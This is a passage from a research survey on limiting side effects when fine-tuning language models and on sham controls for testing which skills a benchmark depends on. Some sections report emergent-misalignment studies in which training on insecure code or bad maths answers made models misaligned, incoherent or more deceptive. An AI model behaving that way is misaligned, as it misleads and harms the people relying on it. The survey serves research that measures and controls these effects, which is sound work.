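*Least but not Last* (2026) reports that low-rank methods that start from different initial values can reach similar accuracy with very different amounts of forgetting. On one task, forgetting ranged from 2 to 27 points among methods with 91.7% to 93.7% accuracy. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that models trained with plain LoRA still lost a substantial amount of earlier skill. Penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks recovered about 4 points, though stronger penalties made the model learn less or learn more slowly. The method uses sample data from the earlier tasks to find those weights and protects whatever the sample contains, so if the sample includes arithmetic, the method will also protect arithmetic from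 suppression.

Low-rank adapters can limit gains on other benchmarks as well as damage. In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned two small models on seven tasks each and tested them on nine other benchmarks. Compared with full fine-tuning, rank-16 adapters avoided 86% of the damage to other benchmarks and kept 95% of the score on the training task, but they produced only 5% of the gains on other benchmarks.

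Those missing gains matter because a manipulation test is meant to detect gains on related benchmarks. The gains under full fine-tuning may not have come from the target skill, in which case it is better that LoRA didn't produce them. Or LoRA may have learned the training task in a narrower way that didn't transfer to other tasks. The 95% figure also makes LoRA look a little better than it is, because it compares scores rather than gains. If full fine-tuning raised a model's score from 70% to 80%, an adapter would raise it to 76%, which is only 60% of the improvement.

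### Smaller steps

A lower learning rate reduces forgetting but usually reduces learning too. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to lower the rate when doing so helps most. Their method, FINCH, lowers it when the model's error on the current examples is high.

The argument has two steps. First, a training step changes the model's old answers by an amount that depends on the learning rate η times the size of the gradient. Second, the size of the gradient is at most a constant times √L, where L is the current error. Together these give

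forgetting in one step ≤ C₁·η·√L + C₂·η²·L

For small steps the first term dominates, and setting η = κ/√L keeps that term constant. If the error falls from 4 to 0.25, the step size rises from κ/2 to 2κ. In practice, FINCH uses a running average of the error and caps the learning rate. The formula is only an upper bound on forgetting, so it gives a reason to use this schedule but doesn't prove that the schedule is the best one.

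Prashant and colleagues tested FINCH on two models and three tasks: facts about fictitious authors, chemistry questions, and following instructions in Galician. For each of the six combinations of model and task, they averaged the change in score on four general benchmarks. Summed over the six combinations, the loss was 61.9 points with standard fine-tuning and 3.9 with FINCH, a reduction of about 93%.

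The next table shows the results for the fictitious authors. DFT gives less weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. The ratio is the points lost elsewhere for each point gained on the new task, which is roughly equivalent to γ/α.

| Method | Qwen3-4B: gain | Change elsewhere | Ratio | Llama-3-8B: gain | Change elsewhere | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 30.0 | −9.6 | 0.32 | 30.5 | −9.0 | 0.30 |
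| SFT, low learning rate | 12.3 | −1.5 | 0.12 | 16.7 | −1.4 | 0.08 |
| Penalty for moving weights | 30.0 | −5.4 | 0.18 | 30.0 | −6.4 | 0.21 |
| DFT | 2.3 | −1.1 | 0.48 | 6.0 | −4.2 | 0.70 |
| LoRA | 28.8 | −7.4 | 0.26 | 29.2 | −5.3 | 0.18 |
| FINCH | 29.8 | +0.1 | 0.00 | 31.5 | −1.2 | 0.04 |

DFT did relatively little damage, but it taught the models so little that it has the worst ratio of damage to gain in the table. LoRA achieved nearly the same gain as standard fine-tuning while avoiding about a quarter of the loss on Qwen and two fifths on Llama. FINCH did far better than either.

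A low learning rate also seems to work fairly well. Prashant and colleagues rightly count its small gain against it, since they want a model that performs well on the new task. For a manipulation test, a gain of 12 points is enough if it comes with few side effects and the benchmark has enough questions to detect the effect of a gain that size. But the table doesn't show whether standard fine-tuning would have done just as little damage if it had been stopped at the same gain.

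Gains can also cancel losses in the averages. FINCH's average change of −1.2 points on Llama combines a fall of 4.2 points on HellaSwag and 2.6 on MMLU with a rise of 2.2 on WinoGrande. A researcher who used HellaSwag as a control would still see a noticeable side effect. FINCH also made Qwen's stated confidence less accurate, though by a smaller amount than standard fine-tuning did.

All of these experiments added knowledge or skill rather than suppressing it. A model that can do addition assigns wrong sums a very low probability. If that probability is 0.0001 for a particular wrong answer, the error is about 9.2, and FINCH will take small steps until such answers become more probable. In Luo and colleagues' grammar experiments, gentle training tended to hide a skill long before erasing it, so FINCH may do the same.

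FINCH also complicates the choice of a control. Suppose the researcher trains a second copy on correct sums, to which the model already gives a probability of 0.99. The error is 0.01, so the formula would make the steps about 30 times as large as for the wrong sums, up to the cap. The two copies would then differ in the size of their training steps as well as in what they learned. The researcher could avoid this by recording the learning rates from one run and using them in both.

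Training on fewer examples is another way to change a model less. In *Learn More, Forget Less*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) first trained a model on all the data for one pass and recorded the size of the gradient for each example. They then restarted training with only the examples whose gradients were of the most common size, which leaves out many trivial or confusing ones. Models trained on half the data, chosen this way, answered medical, legal and financial questions better than models trained on all of it, and they report much less forgetting. Because the selection depends on the model, two models in the same manipulation test would learn from different examples.

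### Training on the model's own answers

RL also tends to change the model less, because the model learns from its own answers. *RL's Razor* (Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal, 2025) argues that online RL, which collects those answers during training, causes less forgetting.

A single question is enough to see why this might be so. Suppose that a model answers it correctly 60% of the time. The smallest change that makes it always correct is to drop the wrong answers and keep the right ones in their old proportions. Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, puts the size of this change at

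log(1/0.6) ≈ 0.5

Now suppose that a researcher fine-tunes the model on correct solutions written in another model's style, and that it would have used this style only 1% of the time. Learning to write only such solutions is a change of

log(1/0.01) ≈ 4.6

Both versions always answer the question correctly, but the second has moved about nine times as far from its starting point. The extra movement is unrelated to the skill and may affect the style of answers to other questions.

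The controlled experiments by Huan and colleagues and by Cheng and colleagues fit this account, since RL did less damage than SFT in both. But RL still lowered some scores in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Harmon and colleagues saw such similar patterns of forgetting in RL and SFT models that they analysed the two together. One of their RL models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, forgot a substantial amount across many subjects. It often failed to respond to the prompt, and some of its answers contained random text in several languages. Their models differ in training data, starting point and much else, so the study can't show that RL and SFT are equally harmful when other factors are held constant. It does show that RL doesn't always prevent side effects.

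RL also restricts which manipulations are possible, because a model can learn from its own successes only if it sometimes succeeds. Prashant and colleagues make a similar point about methods that teach a model by correcting its own attempts, which work poorly when the original model is very unlikely to produce a relevant answer. RL may therefore mainly help a model use a skill it already has. The measured α would then reflect how readily the model uses the skill, and the model's benchmark scores might rise for the same reason.

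Suppressing a skill with RL is harder still. A model that adds correctly 99% of the time produces few wrong answers to reward. And if the grader rewards anything other than the correct number, the model may learn to refuse or write nonsense because that is the easiest way to get the reward.

Researchers can apply part of the same idea to supervised fine-tuning by letting the model write its own training answers and keeping the good ones. Factors other than familiar style also matter. In *Industrial-Instruction*, Bakhtiari, Bashiri and colleagues (2026) made two sets of about 13,600 questions and answers from the same Panasonic technical documents, one written by Claude Opus 4.6 and the other by a Qwen model with 30 billion weights. Small open models trained on Claude's set learned more and kept essentially all of their general knowledge, as measured by MMLU, while those trained on Qwen's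 set forgot a little. Claude's raw data was also much cleaner, so errors in training data may cause forgetting too. Researchers who compare two manipulations should therefore have the same model write the data for both.

### Repair after training

The remaining methods accept the damage and try to undo it. The simplest is merging, which averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models:

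merged weights = c × (original weights) + (1 − c) × (fine-tuned weights)

Harmon and colleagues merged three fine-tuned models with the models they came from. For two, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and OpenThinker3-7B, even a small share of the original weights lowered performance, severely for OpenThinker3. The third, OpenThinker-7B, improved slightly overall but still showed moderate forgetting. Harmon and colleagues suggest that these models had moved too far from their starting points, and that merging more than two models might work better.

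Other results on merging are mixed. In Abro and Tahir's experiments, merging undid 76% of the damage, but in Prashant and colleagues' table it left both models with larger losses than standard fine-tuning. A network's performance halfway between two sets of weights may be far from the average of its performance with each set, so there is little reason to expect merging to work everywhere.

Even when merging works smoothly, it may not help a manipulation test. If the target skill and the side effects both shrink in proportion, then

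(½γ) / (½α) = γ/α

and the error is the same as before.

Abro and Tahir's own method removes noise from the fine-tuning update. For each weight matrix, they subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and split the difference into components, as Shuttleworth and colleagues did with the weights themselves. They assume that the useful part of the training lies in a few strong components and that the rest is random noise. In a matrix of pure noise, the strengths of all the components would fall below a known limit. The method estimates the noise level from the median strength and, for a square matrix, removes every component weaker than about 2.86 times the median. It needs no data or further training.

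They tested it on the 14 fine-tuned models described above. Across the 126 pairings of a model with another benchmark, scores had fallen by at least 3 points in 30, risen by at least 3 in 55, and changed less in 41.

| Method | Damage undone (%) | Other gains kept (%) | Target-task score kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing weak components | 81 | 73 | 97 |
| Merging with the original | 76 | 56 | 98 |

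In the most extreme case, fine-tuning on medical questions lowered a Qwen model's GSM8K score from 93.0% to 1.1%. The repair reversed 88% of that drop, bringing the score back to about 82%. Because the repair moves the weights back towards those of the original model, this recovery is not evidence that the fine-tuned model retained its maths ability in a hidden form.

The method also reversed some shifts in refusal rates. After fine-tuning on another task, the same Qwen model refused 15.6% of harmless requests, up from 2.8%, and the repair brought this down to 4.0%. The repair overcorrected one model, which refused 95% of harmful requests originally, 99.5% after fine-tuning and 91.5% after the repair.

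It is harder to tell whether the repair also undoes the intended change. If a model had risen from 70% to 80% on the target benchmark, keeping 97% of its score would leave it at 77.8%, with only 78% of the gain. The effect on related benchmarks could be larger, because Abro and Tahir count every fall of 3 points or more as damage, including any fall that reflects a real link between skills. Suppose that suppressing arithmetic lowers a GSM8K score by 18 points, of which 15 come from the lost arithmetic. A repair that undid 81% of the whole fall would leave a fall of only 3.4 points, and GSM8K would seem to depend very little on arithmetic.

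If the repair removed only noise, those 15 points would survive. The results suggest that it does separate noise from real gains to some extent, since it kept 73% of the gains on other benchmarks while undoing 81% of the losses. But losing 27% of the gains is a lot if those gains are the evidence. The repair kept the smallest share, 66%, of gains between 3 and 10 points.

Findings also conflict on which components contain the damage. Abro and Tahir remove the weakest components, but Palit and colleagues restored old facts by removing the strongest one, and Shuttleworth and colleagues reduced forgetting by weakening strong new ones. The studies used different models, tasks and stages of training, so each result may hold in its own setting. Abro and Tahir's repair can't help with LoRA, because a rank-16 update has only 16 components of nonzero strength. The median strength in a large matrix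 is therefore zero, and the method removes nothing except rounding errors.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, leave the fine-tuned weights alone and attach a small side network, which adds a correction to the model's internal state just before it chooses each word-piece. A gate reads the prompt and sets the strength of the correction between 0 and 1:

repaired state = fine-tuned state + gate × correction

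They trained side networks for a set of fine-tuned models, using general questions with known answers. The gate learned to open for general prompts and close for prompts from the fine-tuning domain. Another network learned to produce a side network for a new model from the average shift in that model's internal activity on 150 general prompts, so the side network doesn't have to be trained separately for each new model.

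When models had been fine-tuned in domains the system had never seen, their repaired versions reached 93.4% of the original models' average score on 15 general benchmarks and kept 99.5% of the fine-tuned models' domain score. For example, fine-tuning a Qwen model to classify legal clauses had cut its MATH score from 39.3 to 3.6, and the repair raised it to 39.4.

Some of this improvement is new learning. On another benchmark, the same model scored 51.4 originally, 53.8 after fine-tuning and 65.4 after the repair, so the side network can't have only restored what the model had lost. On HumanEval, the repaired model scored 34.8, far below the original 56.1. The 93.4% average combines cases like these, and a repaired score close to the original doesn't show that the original ability has returned.

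The gate would be especially misleading in a manipulation test. Suppose a researcher suppresses arithmetic using bare sums and then applies this repair. The gate closes for bare sums, so the arithmetic score stays low, but it opens for word problems, which look like general questions, so the GSM8K score recovers. The better the repair works as intended, the less GSM8K will seem to depend on arithmetic.

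### Benefits and new confounds

| Method | Main benefit | New confound in a manipulation test |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of original data | 1% largely prevented forgetting of web text in small models | Practises the comparison benchmarks and may restore a suppressed skill |
| Replay written by models | Average score stayed at the original level (39.2 against 39.0) | Choice of data alone can move scores, and outside models can teach new skills |
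| LoRA | Often less forgetting at an equal gain, but not always | May learn a narrow route to the task that doesn't carry over to related benchmarks |
| FINCH | About 93% less forgetting, with similar gains | Step size depends on the data, so a control run may train harder; may hide a skill without erasing it |
| Selecting training examples | Better answers from half the data | Different models learn from different examples |
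| RL on the model's own answers | Usually less damage than SFT | May change how readily a model uses a skill; can reward refusals when suppressing one |
| Merging with the original | Undid 76% of the damage in one study, failed in others | Can shrink the intended change along with the damage |
| Removing weak components | Undid 81% of the damage | Can also undo real effects on related benchmarks |
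| Gated side network | Restored general scores to 93% of the original level | Teaches new skills and can switch off the manipulation on the benchmark under test |

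## Experimental controls that separate the target skill from side effects

No training method prevents every side effect, so a researcher also has to measure the ones that remain. One way is sham fine-tuning, in which the researcher trains another copy of the model for the same length of time, in the same format and with the same settings, but on material that leaves out the target skill. Any change in the sham copy is then a side effect, so a sham run can provide the knowledge of off-target effects that the method by Choo and colleagues assumes the researcher already has.

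### Planning the study

In a hypothetical study, a researcher checks whether a benchmark of maths word problems depends on arithmetic. The researcher trains one copy of a model on wrong sums to suppress its arithmetic, gives another copy sham training, and tests both.

Before training anything, the researcher writes down the expected results and the rules for sorting answers into refused, unreadable, wrong and correct. If the word-problem benchmark depends on arithmetic, the suppressed copy should score at least 8 points below the sham copy on it. The suppressed copy should also do worse on a second benchmark that needs calculation, such as checking restaurant bills. On a reading benchmark, the two copies should score within 2 points of each other. The researcher records these predictions in advance because, with several benchmarks and runs, some scores will differ by chance, and it is easy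 to think of a reason afterwards.

*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) registered rules of this kind in advance. The experiment tested whether small programming models can learn from information about their own errors. A trained model had to beat an untrained one, and then a placebo model trained on the same errors matched to the wrong tasks. With four attempts per task, the model trained on real errors and the untrained model each solved 8 hard tasks, while the placebo solved 10. İşcan acknowledges that these numbers are too small to show that the three models are equally good. But if the model trained on real errors had solved 10, comparing it only with the untrained model would have made the training look useful, even though the placebo did equally well.

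The researcher then needs an independent check that arithmetic changed. The check should include sums in plain sentences as well as bare sums, because a model can fail bare sums and still add correctly elsewhere. If arithmetic hasn't changed, an unchanged benchmark score doesn't show whether the benchmark depends on it. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) ran into a related problem in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* when they fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets known to cause misbehaviour. One model, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed. It may be unusually robust, or the training may have had less effect on it because the low-rank adapters reached the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers.

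The choice of unrelated benchmarks matters because fine-tuning can damage some skills more than others. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,000 synthetic news articles. The model's maths score fell from 49.9 to 24.5, but its score on MuSR, another reasoning test, rose from 39.8 to 40.7. A researcher who used only MuSR as a control might conclude that the articles had specifically suppressed maths.

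The paper's explanation is that the model acquired much of its skill in maths, programming and following instructions after its initial training, and that skills learned late are the easiest to lose. In three of four models, the benchmarks that had gained most from this later training also lost most from fine-tuning (correlations of 0.83 to 0.98), and the correlation in the fourth was 0.56. The invented study should therefore include a fragile control, such as IFEval, as well as the reading benchmark. The sham copy's score on the word-problem benchmark also shows directly how fragile that benchmark is.

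Scores on related benchmarks should rise and fall together, and there is some evidence that they do. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) selected pretraining data to suit each of ten benchmarks in turn. Data chosen for ARC-Easy also improved scores on other tests of knowledge. Data chosen for Winogrande improved scores on another test of language understanding but lowered them on MMLU, so an unrelated score can fall just because training concentrated on something else.

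### Choosing the sham

Training settings are easy to match across runs. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) fixes the learning rate, batch size and number of repetitions for every run and resets the random seed at the start, so the runs differ only in their training examples.

Sham training examples are harder to choose when a study suppresses a skill than when it teaches one. In a study that teaches a skill, the researcher can shuffle the answers among the questions, which preserves the format but removes what there was to learn. Shuffling doesn't work when the study suppresses arithmetic by training on wrong sums, because it produces more wrong sums. Correct sums preserve the format, but the model already knows them, so training on them may hardly change it. They also don't control for the model learning to answer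 everything wrongly. False answers in another subject, such as capital cities, control for that, so the researcher could use both shams. If false capitals lower the word-problem score as much as wrong sums do, the model has probably learned to give wrong answers in general.

Sham training usually does some harm of its own. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and misaligned after 5 to 10 steps of fine-tuning on benign, human-written data. This is a reason to include a sham control, but a badly chosen sham can damage the model more than the real training does.

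*Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) gives an example from a different kind of model, which predicts people's brain activity as they watch films. The negative control was a model trained on real brain responses paired with the wrong moments of film. It scored 0.073 lower than a model trained on the correct pairs, about 95 times the spread between random seeds. The paper concludes that the mismatched training was harmful, and that a model with no such training is a better baseline. In a suppression study, a sham control that did too much harm would hide part of the real effect.

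### Working through the numbers

Suppose that the invented study uses false capitals as its sham and gets these scores:

| Test | Original | Suppressed | Sham |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare sums | 95 | 35 | 93 |
| Word problems | 70 | 45 | 62 |
| Restaurant bills | 64 | 38 | 57 |
| Reading | 80 | 71 | 72 |

Without the sham, the effect on word problems would be

45 − 70 = −25

But the sham copy lost 8 points without losing much arithmetic. Compared with the sham, the effect is

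45 − 62 = −17

The reading scores suggest that the suppression training did slightly more general damage than the sham training, since 71 − 72 = −1. Subtracting this gives

−17 − (−1) = −16

The arithmetic score fell by 93 − 35 = 58 points relative to the sham, so each point lost on arithmetic lowers the word-problem score by about 16/58 = 0.28 points. The naive estimate would have been 25/60 = 0.42 points.

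The figure of −17 is right only if both kinds of training did equal damage to the word-problem score. The reading benchmark is meant to correct for any difference, but the correction assumes that extra damage lowers the reading and word-problem scores equally, which the news-article experiment gives good reason to doubt. If the extra damage lowered the reading score by 1 point and the word-problem score by 5, the true effect of losing arithmetic would be −12.

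Subtraction is also accurate only if the effects are additive, but in the formula score = w × f × k, they multiply. The suppressed copy's score is 45/62 = 73% of the sham copy's, so losing arithmetic removed 27% of the score. On the undamaged model, that would be 27% of 70, or about 19 points, instead of the 17 that subtraction gives.

Finally, the reading benchmark must not depend on arithmetic. Suppose the two kinds of training did equal damage, and the suppressed copy scored 1 point lower on reading only because a few passages ask how many years passed between two events. That point is then a real effect of losing arithmetic, and subtracting it over-corrects, since the right answer is −17. The error grows with the number of such questions. If they had lowered the suppressed copy's reading score to 66, the corrected effect would be

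−17 − (66 − 72) = −11

even though the loss of arithmetic still cost 17 points on the word problems. The researcher should therefore report the result both with and without the last subtraction.

### Published studies with sham training

Matched controls are common in research on emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful material, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. These studies measure behaviour rather than validate benchmarks, but they use the same design.

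For 12 of their 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained a control on the same prompts with good answers instead of bad ones. They scored eight kinds of misbehaviour on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result, leaving out test questions on the same subject as the training. The harmful training averaged 0.233 and the controls averaged −0.023. Ministral-3-14B reached 0.275 after training on secure code, while no other control exceeded 0.090. The secure-code control was the only one that used different prompts from its harmful counterpart, so the researchers treat the result as a possible confound.

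The same study comes close to a manipulation test of GSM8K. Training on a dataset of bad answers to maths questions lowered GSM8K scores by an average of 22.6 points across the eight models, but changed scores on the science test ARC-Challenge by only −0.3 points and on IFEval by +0.7. The 11 datasets that involved no maths lowered GSM8K by an average of 2.5 points. So the large fall was specific to maths, and the models did not learn to answer everything wrongly. But the study did not test arithmetic separately, and the models may have learned to give bad answers to anything that looks like a maths problem while keeping their ability to solve it.

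In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the controls account for much more of the change. Costa and Vicente fine-tuned four models on insecure code and, with the same settings, on secure code. Some tests used open-ended questions, while in others the models answered a questionnaire about moral values as 100 different characters.

| Measure | Original | Secure code (sham) | Insecure code | Share of change also seen in sham |
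|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, alignment | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 | none |
| Qwen3, alignment | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 | 34% |
| GPT-4o, answers at the ends of the scale (%) | 19 | 48 | 73 | 54% |
| Qwen3, coherence | 98.8 | 45.6 | 51.2 | more than 100% |

Sham fine-tuning on secure code harmed Qwen3's coherence slightly more than fine-tuning on insecure code did. Without the sham, the insecure code would have seemed to cause the collapse. Costa and Vicente also measured how consistently a model answered the same question in the same role. Consistency fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code, so four fifths of the apparent effect also appeared with ordinary fine-tuning. This share varies so much between models and measures that a sham result from one model can't be used to correct results from another.

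They also checked general ability with 228 MMLU questions and found no statistically detectable loss in any model, though a test of that size could miss a drop of a few points. They had to exclude a fifth model, DeepSeek-V3.1, because both versions answered most open-ended questions with code. A sham can reveal that kind of format drift but can't recover the answers the model would otherwise have given.

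### Matching how far the models drift

If the sham copy changed less than the suppressed copy, it will underestimate the side effects. Researchers can try to prevent this by making both copies drift equally far from the original. One measure of drift is the distance between the old and new weights. Another is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' predictions, averaged over every position in a sample of general text:

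drift = average of Σ p₀(w) × log[p₀(w) / p(w)]

Here p₀(w) and p(w) are the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to w as the next word-piece, and the sum covers every possible w. The text should contain no arithmetic, since the suppressed copy is meant to behave differently on arithmetic. If the sham copy has drifted less than the suppressed copy, the researcher can train it for longer or at a higher learning rate.

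Weight distance predicts forgetting less reliably than KL divergence does. Pari and colleagues trained a small network to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, and measured how much it forgot about pictures of clothes. KL divergence on the digits explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while three measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58%. Small weight changes sometimes caused forgetting even though some large ones caused none.

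KL divergence is also a weaker guide in language models. It explained 71% of the variation in Pari and colleagues' experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and losses on other tasks, or only 27% of the variation. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge*, the correlations ranged from −0.55 to +0.54 depending on the model, the training data and the benchmark, though each was based on just six cases. Pari and colleagues and *Updating Parametric Knowledge* both measured KL on the new task, so their results may not apply to general text.

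An invented example explains how equal drift can cause unequal damage. Suppose the original model gives the right next word a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 positions, and a single wrong word the remaining 0.1. One fine-tuned copy lowers 0.9 to 0.8 everywhere. Its drift at each position is

0.9 × log(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.037

Another copy is unchanged at 99 positions but lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.012 at the remaining one. The same formula gives about 3.7 at that position, so the copy's average drift over all 100 positions is also 0.037. If both copies always choose the most likely word, the first still gets every word right, while the second gets one wrong. If that word begins the answer, the change might turn every answer into a refusal.

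In the maths experiment by Huan and colleagues, models that drifted by similar amounts had different side effects, although drift was measured as the shift in the models' internal activity instead of KL on general text. On non-reasoning tasks, the RL version shifted by 36.9 and the thinking SFT version by 38.2, yet only the SFT version's IFEval score fell. The direct SFT version shifted three times as far (113.7), but its score fell by about the same amount. Matching drift is therefore a sensible precaution, but the researcher still has to measure the damage on several benchmarks.

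### Several training strengths

Training copies at several strengths gives a dose-response curve, which relates the change in arithmetic to the change in the benchmark score, while a single suppressed copy gives only one point on that curve. These invented results show the difference between the suppressed and sham copies after equal amounts of training. The last column gives an alternative outcome.

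| Training steps | Bare sums | Word problems | Word problems, alternative outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −20 | −6 | −16 |
| 200 | −40 | −11 | −17 |
| 400 | −58 | −17 | −17 |

In the main result, the word-problem score falls by a little under 0.3 points for each point lost in arithmetic at every strength of fine-tuning, as expected if it depends roughly linearly on arithmetic. In the alternative outcome, nearly all of the fall occurs within 100 steps, and the score then stays level while arithmetic keeps getting worse. A change in answer format would explain that pattern better, because models can learn a new format very early. The two outcomes would look identical from the 400-step results alone.

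Side effects also grow with the dose, so a smooth dose-response curve doesn't rule them out. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge*, IFEval scores fell sharply as the learning rate rose, although the training articles had nothing to do with following instructions. The researcher therefore needs a sham run at every dose. Singh says dose-response designs have also been useful for studying leaked test questions, and cites an experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues (2026) that varied the number of copies of a maths test in the training data.

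### Adding and suppressing the skill

General damage should lower the benchmark score whether a run adds the skill or suppresses it, so a researcher who does both can estimate the damage and remove it. Suppose the researcher uses long multiplication, at which the original model scores 50%. One run raises this to 80% and the word-problem score rises by 5 points. Another run, starting again from the original model, lowers it to 20% and the word-problem score falls by 13. If the side effects are the same in both runs, then

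effect of skill + side effects = 5
−effect of skill + side effects = −13

Adding the equations gives side effects of −4 points, and subtracting them gives an effect of 9 points for a 30-point change in skill. Either run alone would have given the wrong estimate of the skill's effect, 5 or 13 points.

The two runs must use the same answer format. If the correct examples include full solutions and the wrong ones are bare numbers, training on the correct examples could improve the model's formatting and training on the wrong ones could worsen it. The scores would then rise and fall as predicted even if the model's arithmetic had not changed.

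Suppressing a skill and then restoring it in the same copy of a model is a weaker test. *Persona Features* reports that a small number of correct examples, from the same subject or a different one, could reverse emergent misalignment caused by insecure code. A score that recovers after retraining therefore doesn't show that the target skill specifically was restored.

### Floors, ceilings and random seeds

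A model that already gets 95% of bare sums right has little room to improve, so the upward run needs harder sums. A model that scores zero can't get any worse. On a multiple-choice test, the floor is usually the score from guessing, and a researcher may need to correct for lucky guesses. In LeakScale, the adapters that had not seen an answer scored between 24.7% and 25.0%, almost exactly chance, so general damage could hardly lower their scores. It could still lower the scores of the adapters that had seen the answer, which would make the effect of exposure look too small.

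Domingues and colleagues adjust for the room left at the top by calculating

adjusted change = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

This can make a modest change look large. Gemma-4-31B's rate of deceptive answers rose 12 points from 70%, which the formula converts to 0.425. Reporting the raw change as well, as they do, avoids misunderstanding. No formula can recover a difference that the test had no room to register, so it is better to choose benchmarks on which the original model scores in the middle of the range.

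The remaining uncertainty comes from chance. Two runs with the same data can end differently because the random seed changes the order of the examples or the starting values of an adapter. Suppose the invented scores are averages over five seeds, and that the suppressed copy differed from the sham copy with the same seed by −17, −9, −24, −14 and −21 points on the word problems. The average is −17, with a standard deviation of 5.9, so the 95% confidence interval is

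−17 ± 2.78 × 5.9/√5 ≈ −24 to −10

The whole interval lies beyond the predicted 8 points. A single seed could have given −9 or −24, and more test questions would not have revealed the difference between seeds.

Pairing runs by seed removes some of the noise. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026), a study of how a single passage affects initial training, did this with eight seeds. Runs with the same seed used the same data in the same order and had identical weights until the step where the passages differed. Many fine-tuning studies, including those by Domingues and colleagues and by Costa and Vicente, have only one run per condition. Their confidence intervals don't cover variation between training runs, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

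### Which results count for or against a benchmark

In the next table, "supports" means the results support the claim that the benchmark depends on arithmetic. All differences are relative to the sham copy.

| Result | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic, word problems and restaurant bills fall, while reading and IFEval don't, across several seeds and strengths | Supports |
| Word problems rise when arithmetic is taught and fall when it is suppressed, with the same answer format | Supports |
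| Questions marked in advance as needing arithmetic go wrong much more often than equally hard questions that don't | Supports |
| Arithmetic falls a long way, including in plain sentences, but word problems match the sham and the confidence interval excludes the predicted fall | Counts against |
| Word problems improve as much after training on shuffled answers as after real arithmetic training | Counts against using a rise in the score as evidence of arithmetic |
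| Arithmetic hardly changes | Decides nothing |
| Every benchmark falls by a similar amount, including reading and IFEval | Decides nothing |
| The sham lowers arithmetic as much as the suppression does | Decides nothing |
| The confidence interval includes both zero and the predicted effect | Decides nothing |
| Scores are at the floor or ceiling, or most answers are refused or unreadable | Decides nothing |
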